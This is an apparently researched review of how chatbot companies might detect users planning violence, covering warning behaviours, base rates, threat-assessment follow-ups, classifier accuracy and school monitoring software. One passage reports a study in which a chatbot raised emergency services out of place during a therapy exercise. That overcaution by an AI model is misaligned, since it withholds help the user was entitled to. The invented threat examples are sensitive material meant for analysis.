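Meloy and O'Toole list eight warning behaviours that an assessor should look for. For each one, the table gives an invented example of how it might appear in a chat and a harmless user who might write much the same thing.

| Warning behaviour | In a chat | Harmless user |
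|---|---|---|
| Pathway: researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack | Asks when a named building is busiest and which doors stay unlocked | A novelist, or someone organising an event |
| Fixation: a growing, unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause | Brings every conversation back to the manager who dismissed him | An employee suing over an unfair dismissal |
| Identification: wanting to be a warrior, or like an earlier attacker | Asks the chatbot to call him by a school shooter's name | A teenager trying to shock |
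| Novel aggression: a first violent act that tests whether he can do it | Writes that he killed a cat to see how it felt | A writer inventing a killer's childhood |
| Energy burst: more frequent or more varied activity about the target | Asks forty questions about one politician in two days, after months of occasional complaints | A student with an essay due |
| Leakage: telling a third party about the intent to harm | Writes that his colleagues will pay on Friday | Someone letting off steam after work |
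| Direct threat: telling the target or the police | Asks for help wording a death threat to his former wife | A woman who pastes in a threat she has received |
| Last resort: growing desperation, with violence as the only way out | Writes that he has run out of options and it ends this week | A suicidal user who would never hurt anyone else |

A chatbot company can see some of these warning signs better than others. It knows the time of every message, so it could spot a burst of activity that a friend might miss. But it learns about a first violent act only if the user mentions it, and would see a direct threat only if the user drafted it in the chat.

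Attackers' conversations with chatbots have contained pathway behaviour. Five days before Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he asked ChatGPT about an explosive called Tannerite and how much he could legally buy, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). Mother Jones (2026) reports that the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University had asked when the student union was busiest and what happens to school shooters in court, and had also written about suicide. Many harmless people ask any one of these questions, so a reviewer would have to consider them together.

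### Why attackers' records cannot give a false-alarm rate

Studies of past attackers include no harmless people, so they cannot show how many harmless people a warning sign would wrongly flag. At best, they estimate sensitivity, the share of attackers who showed the sign. Silver and colleagues call their study "purely descriptive" and warn against using its findings as a checklist or to predict who will become violent.

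The FBI's figures show that 56% of the attackers leaked their intent, but not how often harmless people say similar things. If one harmless person in a thousand does so in a year, leakage has a likelihood ratio of 560. Starting from the earlier odds of 1 to 12 million, the chance that a person who leaks is a mass attacker would then be about 1 in 21,000. If the rate is one in twenty, the ratio is only 11 and the chance falls to about 1 in 1.1 million.

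Partner violence had preceded 67% to 75% of killings by intimate partners, according to *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* (Rumpf, Horn and colleagues, 2024), but far fewer than 1% of cases of partner violence end in death. Someone who read only the killers' files would see violence in most of them and might conclude that a violent partner will probably kill.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. After an attack, investigators interview people who knew the attacker and search his belongings. They may record an argument with a supervisor as a concerning behaviour, even if nobody had thought about it for months. Investigators don't examine ordinary people's lives this closely, so we don't know how many such behaviours they would find.

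Charles Whitman's psychiatrist faced the same problem in 1966. Whitman told him that he had fantasised about going up a tower at the University of Texas with a deer rifle and shooting people. Five months later, he shot dozens of people from that tower. His remark was very clear leakage. Meloy and O'Toole report that the psychiatrist later defended his decision not to act by saying that other students often made similar references to violence. He misjudged Whitman, but he may well have been right that the other students were not a threat.

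### How common the signs are among everyone else

To fill the gap, researchers have to count the same signs in people who have attacked nobody. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the general population to measure how common indicators of violent extremism are. Such a survey supplies the denominator of a likelihood ratio, as long as it defines the indicator the same way the study of attackers does.

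The FBI's figures allow an estimate of the likelihood ratio for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Silver and colleagues found them in 30 of the 63 shooters, including 21 who had shown them in the year before the attack. Those 21 are a third of the sample, whereas about 4% of US adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. The likelihood ratio is about 8, which shortens odds of 1 to 12 million to about 1 to 1.4 million. The files had too little information to tell whether another 28 shooters had been suicidal, but even if all 28 had been in the year before the attack, the ratio would rise only to about 19. Suicidal thoughts are therefore almost no reason to suspect a user of planning a massacre, though they are a good reason to offer him help.

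Mental illness seems to be an even weaker warning sign. The FBI could confirm a diagnosis for 25% of the shooters, while surveys suggest that 46% of US adults meet the criteria for a mental disorder at some point in their lives. The two figures measure different things, since many people who meet the criteria are never diagnosed, but they give no reason to treat a user's mention of a diagnosis as a warning sign.

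Threats at school are also much more common than killings. Reddy and colleagues cite estimates that in 1996 about one in 15 US students was threatened or injured with a weapon at school. The chance of dying at school by homicide or suicide was at most one in a million. Being threatened or injured was therefore at least 60,000 times more likely.

A more direct method would be to find people who show a warning sign and follow them to see who attacks. Paul Gill, who co-wrote *The Base Rate Study*, has worked on the two main obstacles, the low base rate and the long observation period. At the US rate of one active shooter a year for every 8.4 million people, a study that followed a million people for ten years would record about one attack on average. Even if researchers could select 10,000 people who were each a thousand times more dangerous than average, they would see only about 12 attacks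 in a decade. They would also have to decide whether to intervene.

An easier compromise is to compare attackers with people who had worried somebody but stayed peaceful. *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) reports that in such comparisons, school shooters and terrorists showed several of the eight behaviours more often, but leakage was not always one of them. Leakage could still help distinguish attackers from the general population. Many people in the peaceful groups probably came to the authorities' attention because of something they had said, so leakage would be common in both groups however rare it is elsewhere.

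### Whether writing to a chatbot is leakage

An attacker who tells a chatbot about his intentions has arguably committed "leakage" as Meloy and O'Toole define it. They require communication to a third party, but they count letters, diaries, journals and "future means of social communication that are yet to be invented". One of their examples is Sirhan Sirhan, who wrote "RFK must die" repeatedly in his diary for months before he killed Robert Kennedy. If a private diary qualifies, it would be odd to exclude a chat that a company stores, scans and sometimes reads. Mother Jones also describes lengthy conversations with chatbots as expanding the scope of leakage.

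There are good reasons to doubt that conversations with a chatbot count as leaking, though. Rumpf and colleagues define leaking broadly, to include an interest in earlier attacks as well as announcements of a new one, but they require that people who might disapprove could observe the behaviour early enough to intervene. A chatbot can disapprove only in a limited sense, and the user's friends and teachers don't see the conversation. Varga argues in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (2026) that private conversations with AI give threat assessors and communities no signal to act on. He developed a product that monitors such conversations, so he has an interest in making this argument, but he is right that classmates can't report a chat they haven't seen.

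Researchers treat private writing inconsistently. Silver and colleagues list journals among the places where leakage may appear, but they also use journals and computer drives as evidence of planning that other people probably couldn't have known about until after the attack. The sensible test is whether anybody could have read the words in time. That test includes the Columbine attackers' website but excludes the tapes that police found in one attacker's bedroom afterwards. Even a public post can appear too late, as happened when Robert Bowers attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* identifies only one of his posts as leakage, and he published it a minute before he went in.

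By that test, a chat counts as leakage when the company's software can flag it and somebody has time to read it. Van Rootselaar's conversations of June 2025 clearly qualify. The same words typed into a program running on the user's own computer would be closer to the tapes in the bedroom.

Leakage rates among past attackers don't carry over to chatbots. Of the 79 mass shooters in Peterson and colleagues' study who leaked, 52 did so in person and only ten online, and nearly all of these attacks took place before chatbots were in wide use. Attackers may confide more in a chatbot because their family won't find out, or less if they know that a company is watching. Telling a colleague that you want to shoot everyone in the office can get you fired, which discourages people who don't mean it. Typing it to a chatbot feels free of consequences, so more of them will probably do it, and the words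 will then be weaker evidence of a threat than they were in the FBI's files.

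## What happened to people who made threats or were rated high risk

Follow-up studies start with people who made a threat, or whom an assessor rated as dangerous, and count how many became violent. Unlike attackers' files, they include people who never hurt anyone, so they can give a positive predictive value. The published values range from about 3% to 74%. The studies followed very different people for different lengths of time and counted different acts as violence, from a shove to a killing.

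### Threats by school students

Virginia has required a threat assessment team in every public school since 2014. Cornell and Maeng (2020), in *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy*, examined 1,865 cases from the first school year, all of them threats to harm someone else. Almost a quarter were threats to kill. In 97% of cases the school knew of no attempt to carry out the threat. School staff stopped 49 students who tried, and another 13 carried out their threats, mostly by getting into a fight. The incidents included a stabbing with a pen, but no shootings or serious injuries.

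The 3% is a rough estimate because each school could report at most five cases: the most serious, the least serious and the three most recent. Schools that handled dozens of threats therefore left most of them out.

The next figures cover 2016 to 2018, when the state asked for details only if the team had given the threat its highest rating and the student had then tried to carry it out. There were 18 such cases among 8,683 threats to others, or 0.2%. This count leaves out all students who attacked someone after a team gave them a lower rating. In 2014–15, only 16 of the 62 attempts came from students with the highest rating. If schools counted attempts the same way in both periods, the later figure may leave out about three quarters of them.

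*Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) found a higher rate in Florida, where 1,533 of 14,126 assessments (10.9%) preceded an attack. Only 38 of the attacks, about one for every 370 assessments, caused a serious injury. Another Florida study, summarised in NCJA's *Florida school threat assessments widely successful, study finds*, covered more than 23,000 assessments in 2021–22 and found that students carried out about 6% of the threats. The gap between these figures from the same state suggests that the rate depends heavily on which cases and acts the researchers include.

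Teams can partly distinguish the more dangerous threats from the others. Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, compares the Florida results with a study in five states. Students attempted violence after 29% to 30% of the threats that teams rated very serious, 22% to 33% of those rated serious, and 7% to 8% of those rated transient, meaning the team saw no real risk from the student. About 10% of all assessed students attempted violence. A "very serious" rating therefore raised the odds of an attempt from about 1 to 9 to about 3 to 7, a likelihood ratio of just under 4.

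Even so, many attempts may come from students with low ratings, because there are so many of them. Suppose teams assess 1,000 threats and rate 850 of them transient. If 7% of the transient threats and 30% of the others lead to an attempt, about 60 attempts follow threats rated transient and 45 follow the rest. Daviess concludes that teams had identified most of the students who attempted violence as serious threats. The rates in the same article fit that conclusion only if teams also rated many cases as no threat at all and those cases hardly ever led to violence.

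Daviess also describes a 2013 case in which a high school student in Denver, Colorado, killed another student and himself after a team had rated him a low-level risk. The team had not considered all the available information, and its safety plan lacked sufficient follow-up. More careful work might have prevented the killing. But teams rate so many students as low risk that a few of those students will be violent even if every team does its job well.

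### Adults who threatened someone

Evidence about adults in the general population is much weaker. Almond and colleagues surveyed 257 people in the United States and Canada who said they had made an explicit threat of violence between 2015 and 2020. The researchers recruited them on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online jobs for pay. They excluded anyone who had made the threat in the same situation as a violent act, such as a robber who threatens his victim. Each person answered one survey, looking back on the threat and what happened afterwards.

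Of the 257 people, 133 (52%) said they had later committed or attempted violence, which could mean using a weapon but also pushing or spitting. The survey asked about the eight warning behaviours described earlier. The table gives the share of people in each group who reported them, with likelihood ratios calculated from the study's counts.

| Warning behaviour | Later violent (133) | Not violent (124) | Likelihood ratio |
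|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 61% | 14% | 4.4 |
| Novel aggression | 62% | 15% | 4.1 |
| Identification | 62% | 16% | 3.8 |
| Energy burst | 65% | 17% | 3.8 |
| Pathway | 68% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Last resort | 61% | 19% | 3.3 |
| Fixation | 67% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Direct threat | 83% | 73% | 1.1 |

A direct threat to the target did almost nothing to distinguish the two groups, partly because nearly everyone in a study of threateners had made one. The other ratios look useful, but an assessor can't multiply them together, because people who reported one of these behaviours usually reported several. Almond and colleagues tested how much each sign added to the others. On its own, pathway behaviour was associated with about 11 times the odds of violence. When their model also included energy burst and novel aggression, the odds ratio was 4.0 for pathway behaviour, 3.5 for energy burst and 2.9 for novel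 aggression. Leakage has the highest ratio in the table but added nothing significant to a model that already included those three.

All of these numbers are suspect. Twenty-four people, or 9% of the sample, reported that they had killed someone or tried to, which is very hard to believe of paid survey-takers, 95% of whom had at least some college education. Some of them probably misread the question or ticked boxes carelessly. The researchers threw out 88 of 345 responses because people gave inconsistent answers about whom they had threatened, but a single check won't catch everyone. Someone who ticks "yes" without reading will seem to have shown many warning behaviours and to have been violent, which makes the signs look more predictive than they are. Almond and colleagues acknowledge that measuring both the behaviours and the violence in one survey may have inflated the links between them,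 and they call for studies that follow people from the moment of the threat.

### Patients and offenders rated high risk

Psychiatric hospitals and prisons have much more experience checking risk ratings against what people later did. They use two main kinds of rating. In actuarial scoring, the assessor scores a person on a fixed set of items, combines the scores with a formula, and looks up how often people with the same total were violent in earlier studies. In structured professional judgement, the assessor works through a standard list of risk factors, then uses their own judgement to rate the person's risk as low, moderate or high.

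Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, reviewed 73 samples with 24,847 people. The tools for predicting violence gave a moderate or high rating to 92% of the people who later became violent, but also to 64% of those who did not, so the violent group was only 1.4 times as likely to get such a rating (the likelihood ratio). In the median sample, 41% of those with a moderate or high rating became violent. The median share of violent people in these samples was 32%, so an assessor who rated everybody dangerous would have been right almost as often. Fazel and colleagues reported medians because the base rates varied too much for them to pool the predictive values.

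The tools were better at identifying people who would not become violent. Of those rated low risk, 91% were not violent. Counting only "high" ratings as positive reduces false alarms but misses more of the people who become violent.

In *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, Singh, Fazel and colleagues (2014) compared yearly rates of violence among people rated high risk, to see whether the rating means the same thing in different places. They used 57 samples with 13,045 participants. The median rate was 12.9%, but a quarter of the samples had rates below 6.5%, another quarter had rates above 19%, and the full range was 0% to 100%. The extremes are partly due to the method, because the researchers divided each rate by the length of the follow-up. If 10% of the patients on a ward hit someone within a month, the yearly rate works out at 120%, which they capped at 100%.

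Very little of this variation was due to chance. The odds of violence among high-risk people rose by 7% for every percentage point of violence among the people with lower ratings in the same sample. If 30% of the lower-rated patients in one hospital are violent and 10% in another, a high-risk patient in the first hospital has nearly four times the odds of being violent as one in the second. This kind of difference follows from Bayes' theorem. Singh and colleagues concluded that nobody can attach a fixed probability to a high rating without knowing the local base rate, and they knew of no resource where clinicians could look it up.

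A newer review suggests that little has improved. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covers 50 studies of 10,460 people after their release from secure psychiatric hospitals. Predictive values for violent reoffending ranged from 30% to 74%, but only nine studies reported such measures. The reviewers judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias. Only one study checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk went on to offend. Nearly all the studies relied on official crime records, which miss unreported violence.

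### Scores or judgement

Psychologists have argued for decades about which kind of rating is better. Supporters of actuarial scoring argue that two assessors with the same file should reach the same score, whatever they think of the patient, and that the score comes with a number others can check. Critics reply that the number describes a group, so if 30% of past patients with a certain score were violent, this patient doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of being violent. Insurers and doctors reason from groups to individuals all the time, so this objection doesn't seem to make scores useless. The finding by Singh and colleagues is a stronger objection, because it shows that the rate of violence among patients with the same score varies from place to place.

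Judgement tools and actuarial tools are about equally accurate. Fazel and colleagues found no advantage for actuarial tools, contrary to some earlier reviews. Ogonah and colleagues compared tools by the probability that a randomly chosen person who became violent had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, which would be 50% if the scores were random. It was 69% for both the HCR-20, the best-known judgement tool, and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a leading actuarial one. Singh and colleagues found more violence among people rated high risk by judgement than among those with high actuarial scores, but they thought the cut-offs were a better explanation for this than greater accuracy.

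Supporters of structured judgement also argue that an assessment should prevent violence rather than forecast it. An actuarial score often depends on a person's history, which treatment can't change. A clinician who has thought about why a person becomes violent may see that he needs medication or should live somewhere else. But Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients* that there was no current evidence that structured judgement could prevent violence. They suspected that the tools list factors that predict violence without causing it, so treating those factors may achieve little.

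For a company that reviews chats, using a structured approach matters more than which of the two approaches it chooses. Fazel and colleagues preferred either one to unaided clinical opinion because structured tools are more transparent and reliable. A company could not use an existing actuarial table anyway, since nobody has scored chatbot users and then followed them up.

### How intervention hides the outcome

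People who assess a threat usually try to do something about it. In the first Virginia sample, schools told the student's parents in 82% of cases, watched the student more closely in 55%, suspended the student from school in 43%, and protected or warned the intended target in 38%.

Suppose teams give 100 students the highest rating and 30 of them attempt violence. The schools' records would not show how many would have tried if nobody had intervened. If 60 would have, the rating was right about 60 students and the intervention stopped 30 of them. If only the same 30 would have, the rating was wrong about 70 students and the intervention stopped no one. Cornell and Maeng say that the low rate of attempts does not show that the assessments prevented anything, since many of the threats were never serious.

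Intervention can also distort comparisons between ratings. Schools and hospitals give the most help to the people they are most worried about, so when that help works, high ratings look less accurate than they were. Closer supervision makes high ratings look more accurate if staff notice a punch from a high-risk patient that they would have missed from someone else. A harsh response might also cause violence, such as when a suspension gives an angry student a new grievance. These effects may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

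Fazel and colleagues checked whether intervention had prevented much of the predicted violence by comparing two kinds of study. In prospective studies, staff may know the ratings and act on them, while in retrospective studies, researchers work out the ratings later from old files. If intervention had prevented much violence, the tools should have looked less accurate in the prospective studies. They didn't, but this is a weak test, because staff in the retrospective studies were presumably also treating the patients they thought dangerous. Very few researchers have studied the question directly. *Intervening factors between risk of violence and aggressive behaviours among forensic inpatients*, a review of research on patients in secure hospitals, found only nine relevant studies, most without any follow-up over time.

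The best way to separate prediction from prevention is a randomised trial. Dewey Cornell, Korrie Allen and Xitao Fan ran one on the Virginia school guidelines, which Cornell had developed. According to Daviess, students in schools using the guidelines were more likely than those in the control group to receive counselling and a parent conference, and less likely to be given a long suspension or moved to another kind of school. These are benefits, especially for students who were never dangerous, but they concern what schools did, and Daviess gives no result for violence.

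Measuring a programme's effect on serious violence would take a very large trial. At Florida's rate of one serious injury per 370 assessments, researchers would need about 35,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that a programme had halved such injuries, and more if they randomised whole schools. School shootings are too rare for such a trial to be feasible. The existing research is also narrow. *Holding collaboration together* cites a review in which 18 of 23 articles on school threat assessment studied some version of Cornell's guidelines.

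### What carries over to chatbot users

The percentages do not carry over to chatbot users, because somebody had already worried enough about these students to call in a team, and most of the patients had already been violent or broken the law. Ogonah and colleagues cite a violent reoffending rate of about 4% a year among people released from secure hospitals, which is hundreds of thousands of times the rate of mass attacks assumed for chatbot users in the earlier example. A company would be badly mistaken to expect 30% of its own referrals to be right based on the 30% figure for "very serious" school threats.

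The likelihood ratio is a better figure to borrow. It measures how much a careful assessment adds to what people already knew. School teams, who can talk to the student, his teachers and his parents, achieved a ratio of a little under 4. The earlier three-stage screening example assumed a ratio of 90 for the final investigation, which made 38% of referrals correct. With a ratio of 4, about 2.6% would be correct.

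The comparison is inexact because the school figure is mostly about fights, and successful intervention may have lowered it. The figure is also a poor guide to how well employees screen new flags, because much of what software flags is probably fiction or jokes, which are easy to dismiss. School teams' work is closer to the final investigation, since they start with cases that have already worried somebody. Investigators at a company also have less information than a school team, so it would be surprising if they did twenty times better.

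The follow-up periods are also too long for OpenAI's test of an "imminent" risk. At the median yearly rate that Singh and colleagues found, a high-risk patient has about a 1 in 400 chance of being violent in any given week. Almost none of the research helps an assessor judge whether someone will attack within days or in three years. These tools were not built to show a reviewer that violence is imminent.

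Schools also have gentler options. According to Daviess, the police took action after fewer than 2% of assessments in two large studies, and most students went back to their own school. When a threat has a 7% chance of leading to a fight, a talk with a counsellor is a sensible response and does little harm if no fight was coming. An AI company has no counsellor who can see the user the next morning. It also has trouble learning whether its judgement was right. A school will usually hear if a student attacks someone after it has assessed them, but a company that has banned a user and called the police may hear nothing more unless the police tell it or the user appears in the news.

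## How well classifiers and language models detect violent intent

A company can test its detectors without waiting for an attack by collecting messages, asking experts to mark the threatening ones, and counting how often the software's labels match theirs. Researchers have often run such tests for suicide, but much less often for threats to other people. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) found only a few earlier studies of life-threatening language, several of them on Urdu. Detectors do very well on invented messages about violence, but there are good reasons to expect them to do worse in real use.

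### Invented messages and conversations

The best result comes from a filter built by the health technology company Verily. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,800 messages written by language models. Half described a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, abuse or violence towards others, and half were harmless. Two clinicians labelled the messages and agreed almost every time. The filter recognised 118 of the 119 messages about violence towards others (a sensitivity of 99.2%) and mistakenly put only eight other messages in that category (a specificity of 99.5%).

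This test was easy because the harmless messages were about topics like appointments, insurance, lab results and diet, while 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. The dataset's list of harmless topics doesn't include thrillers, jokes or quarrels with a boss.

Nelson and colleagues also ran two general-purpose filters on the same messages. OpenAI's public moderation model flagged 91.6% of the messages about violence and only one of the 900 harmless ones. A model from Nvidia flagged every message about violence, but also 24% of the harmless ones.

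Both filters had higher false alarm rates on 794 messages from real people, all related to mental health. Verily's filter wrongly flagged 14.1% of the harmless messages, up from 0.8% of the harmless invented ones, and OpenAI's rate rose from 0.1% to 10.1%. The real messages concerned suicide and self-harm rather than violence, but the problem would probably be similar for threats, since harmless messages are harder to recognise when they are on the same subject as dangerous ones.

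Whole conversations are closer to what a chatbot company has to judge. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a Sword Health system on 662 conversations. A language model played the user, working from profiles based on Reddit posts. For the violent users, the researchers rewrote the posts from the point of view of the person who wanted to hurt someone. Five psychologists labelled the conversations. For harm to others, the system had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 93%.

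The system flagged 15% of the safe conversations, even though a second model rechecks every flag to filter out metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past events. Specificity for self-harm was 100%, so all of the false alarms must have been for violence.

The experts who set the labels don't always agree either. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the five psychologists scored 0.79 for whole conversations but 0.60 for individual turns. They usually agreed on whether a conversation contained a risk, but differed more about when it appeared. *K-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots in mental health conversations, found that pairs of clinicians gave the same rating of a risk's severity 75.3% of the time. An AI judge matched the clinicians' consensus 82.5% of the time. A consensus is easier to match than one colleague's opinion because it reduces the effect of individual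 mistakes, so the higher figure doesn't show that the AI is better than a clinician.

*GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a classifier for unsafe prompts, attributes a substantial share of the classifier's apparent errors to labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. Once a detector is fairly accurate, a higher score may only mean that it has learned the labellers' habits.

### Signs spread across a conversation

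Van Rootselaar wrote about gun violence over several days, and other users may reveal even less at a time. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether chatbots respond when a user mentions worrying details gradually. The researchers wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking and answering a friend, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version the user mentioned all five in the last message, and in the other, one every five turns. Community mental health workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside.

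GPT-5.5 met their standard in 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together and in 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 met it in 97% and 87%, respectively. The workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were spread out.

Peart and colleagues did not include threats to others. They tested the chatbots with reasoning switched off and scored their replies rather than flags. A separate detector that reads the whole conversation might do better. Areias and colleagues found that their system was no less accurate in longer conversations, although their longest category began at only 19 turns. But a detector that scores each message separately would miss a user who mentions a grudge on Monday, a new rifle on Wednesday and his old office's opening hours on Friday.

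OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that let ChatGPT take account of earlier signs of danger for a limited time. In tests where a user might harm others, the rate of safe replies rose by 16% in long conversations and by 52% across separate conversations. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so 16% could mean a rise from 50% to 58% or from 80% to 93%. People showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes. That is reassuring for most users, but it is not a false-alarm rate, and it is little evidence of how the notes affect someone who has spent three months writing a crime novel with ChatGPT.

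### What detectors misread

Fiction and role-play are probably the most obvious problem. A novelist may ask a chatbot to play a hostage-taker and then argue with him for an hour. Each message looks like part of a real threat, and the message that explains the role-play may be hundreds of messages back. Some users never say they are role-playing.

A current language model should recognize "I could murder a curry" as a figure of speech for being hungry, although a simple blocklist might flag it. Jokes are harder, because a boy who fails a test and writes that he'll shoot up the school is using the same words as some real attackers.

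Questions about news and history become suspicious when one person asks many of them. A single question from a pupil about how Lee Harvey Oswald got a rifle into the Texas School Book Depository is unlikely to worry anyone, but twenty such questions in one evening might.

Someone can also be furious without planning violence. A woman whose husband has left may write that she wants to smash his face in, and then ask for help with the divorce papers. *Words Like Knives* (2025) tested how well models sort statements from relationship conflicts into four categories by how problematic they are. The models' F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value, ranged from 37.6 to 52.7 out of 100. The models were also given information about each couple's past, but this extra context sometimes seemed to make them judge harmful statements too leniently.

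Descriptions of intrusive thoughts can be mistaken for threats. A new mother might write that she keeps picturing herself stabbing her baby, and that she is frightened and has locked the knives away. Such unwanted thoughts are a well-known symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they typically horrify the people who have them. Her message resembles a threat because it contains a victim, a weapon and a recurring idea. Her fear and the locked-up knives are signs that it isn't one, but a reviewer who doesn't know about intrusive thoughts could easily read even her locking up the knives as evidence of danger.

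Dialect and second-language writing cause misunderstandings too. A German speaker might translate "ich mach ihn fertig" as "I'll finish him" when he only means to tell off his flatmate. These tests do not show how many more false alarms such writers get, because Nelson and colleagues used only English messages, and Peart and colleagues wrote every user's lines in the same informal young person's English. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) examines how models given different demographic personas respond to a conflict, but not whose messages they wrongly flag. A company could measure the difference by asking people who know a dialect to label a sample of messages in it, then comparing false-alarm rates.

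Detectors can also miss serious statements that are mildly worded. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a small pilot study, all ten therapy and companion bots reacted to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three missed what a depressed girl meant when she planned to join her AI friends "in eternity". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a chatbot that treated a user's remark that they wondered about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis line.

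Other chatbots alert too readily. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite brought up emergency services during a controlled therapy exercise about a sexual assault. An AI judge marked this as a mistake. The paper acknowledges that the judge may be unreliable, but the advice does seem out of place.

A system that relies too much on explicit wording can make both kinds of mistake, as in the earlier example of the two tenants.

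### Test sets and real traffic

About a third of the conversations in Areias and colleagues' test were about harming others. Such conversations are far rarer in real traffic, so a much larger share of the flags there will be false.

The best evidence from real conversations concerns self-harm. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations that users of Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support, had agreed to share for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for risk of suicide or self-harm.

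Psychologists reviewed every September 2025 conversation that the model had flagged at least once, unless Ash's own classifier had already caught it. They found no such risk in 231 of the 276 they read. Because the psychologists couldn't sustain that much reviewing, the researchers required three flags out of four for the December conversations. That left 68 to review, of which 33 were false alarms.

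Psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the model had classified them. Six contained a real risk. At the stricter threshold, the model had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so 55% of its flags were right. That is a good result, but with only six cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

Such conversations are rarer in a general chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI gave no figure for violence towards others, and warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates significantly.

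To see the reason for this warning, suppose that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and that the detector catches all of these but also flags one in 10,000 of the other messages. Half its flags would be false, so the measured rate would be double the true one. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one message in 10,000, testers would have to run it on about 30,000 harmless messages without a false flag. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because reviewers would have to read about a million random messages to find 100 real cases. If one user in 120,000 has a credible plan for a mass attack, as in the earlier example, reviewers would have to read the chats of 12 million people to find 100 planners.

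The table applies the published error rates to traffic in which one message or conversation in 10,000 is a real case.

| Detector | Real cases in the test | Flags correct in the test | Flags correct if 1 in 10,000 is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter, violence (Nelson and colleagues) | 6.6% | 94% | 2% |
| Sword Health's system, violence (Areias and colleagues) | 32% | about 86% | 0.13% |
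| Slingshot's language model, self-harm (Stamatis and colleagues) | 1% | 55% | 1.2% |

The last column is optimistic for the two violence detectors, since it is right only if they do as well with real people as with invented ones. Test sets can also be too hard. OpenAI chooses conversations for its tests that are likely to go wrong, and says that its error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. Hard cases are useful for improving a model, but a company that wants to know how many of its flags are false has to label a random sample of its own traffic, as Stamatis and colleagues did.

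### Labels and later violence

All of these figures measure the software's agreement with people who judged a text. None of the tests tracked whether the writers later attacked anyone, and in the tests on violence most of the writers were fictional. A perfect score would mean that the software can find the texts that worry a psychologist. By that standard, OpenAI's software was right to flag Van Rootselaar's first account, but it would have been equally right to flag a thousand other people who wrote the same things and never hurt anyone.

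Experts' judgments can be poor predictors of what happens later. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the final contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. A detector that reproduced those judgments exactly would have missed the same 88%.

Testers also can't check calibration without knowing what users later did. Psychologists can say whether a 10% risk of violence seems reasonable for a given chat, but they can't tell from the chats whether about 10% of users given that estimate go on to commit violence.

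A better test would use chats from people who went on to attack and from similar people who did not. Companies have plenty of chats from people who did not attack, but chats from known attackers are scarce, and some are in police files or, like Van Rootselaar's, the subject of a court dispute. Even if researchers obtained the chats of 20 attackers and the software flagged 18 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 68% to 99%.

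## What other flagging systems have recorded

AI companies have published almost nothing about what became of the users they flagged. Schools, social media companies and the British government have run flagging systems for longer, and reporters, auditors and academics have obtained figures on several of them. The figures show how many flags led to action, but rarely whether the flagged person would have hurt anyone.

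### Software that reads pupils' writing

Thousands of US school districts use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they may hurt themselves or others. About 1,500 districts use a product called Gaggle, according to the digital rights group EFF. Gaggle says its trained staff remove false positives before they alert a school. Pupils suing one district allege that contractors do this work, according to the AI Incident Database.

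That district is Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the alert data through a public records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials considered almost two thirds of the alerts nonissues, including more than 200 caused by homework. If Gaggle's staff do check every flag, these false alarms passed a human review.

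Officials called pupils from a photography class to the principal's office because the software Gaggle had detected nudity in their pictures. Gaggle had already deleted the pictures from the pupils' accounts, but some pupils had copies, which showed that the flag was a false alarm. The district later changed the settings to reduce such flags.

Just over a third of the alerts concerned something officials thought was real, though not necessarily violence. Officials also say Gaggle has detected "dozens" of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If there were 50, all within the ten months, they made up about 4% of the alerts.

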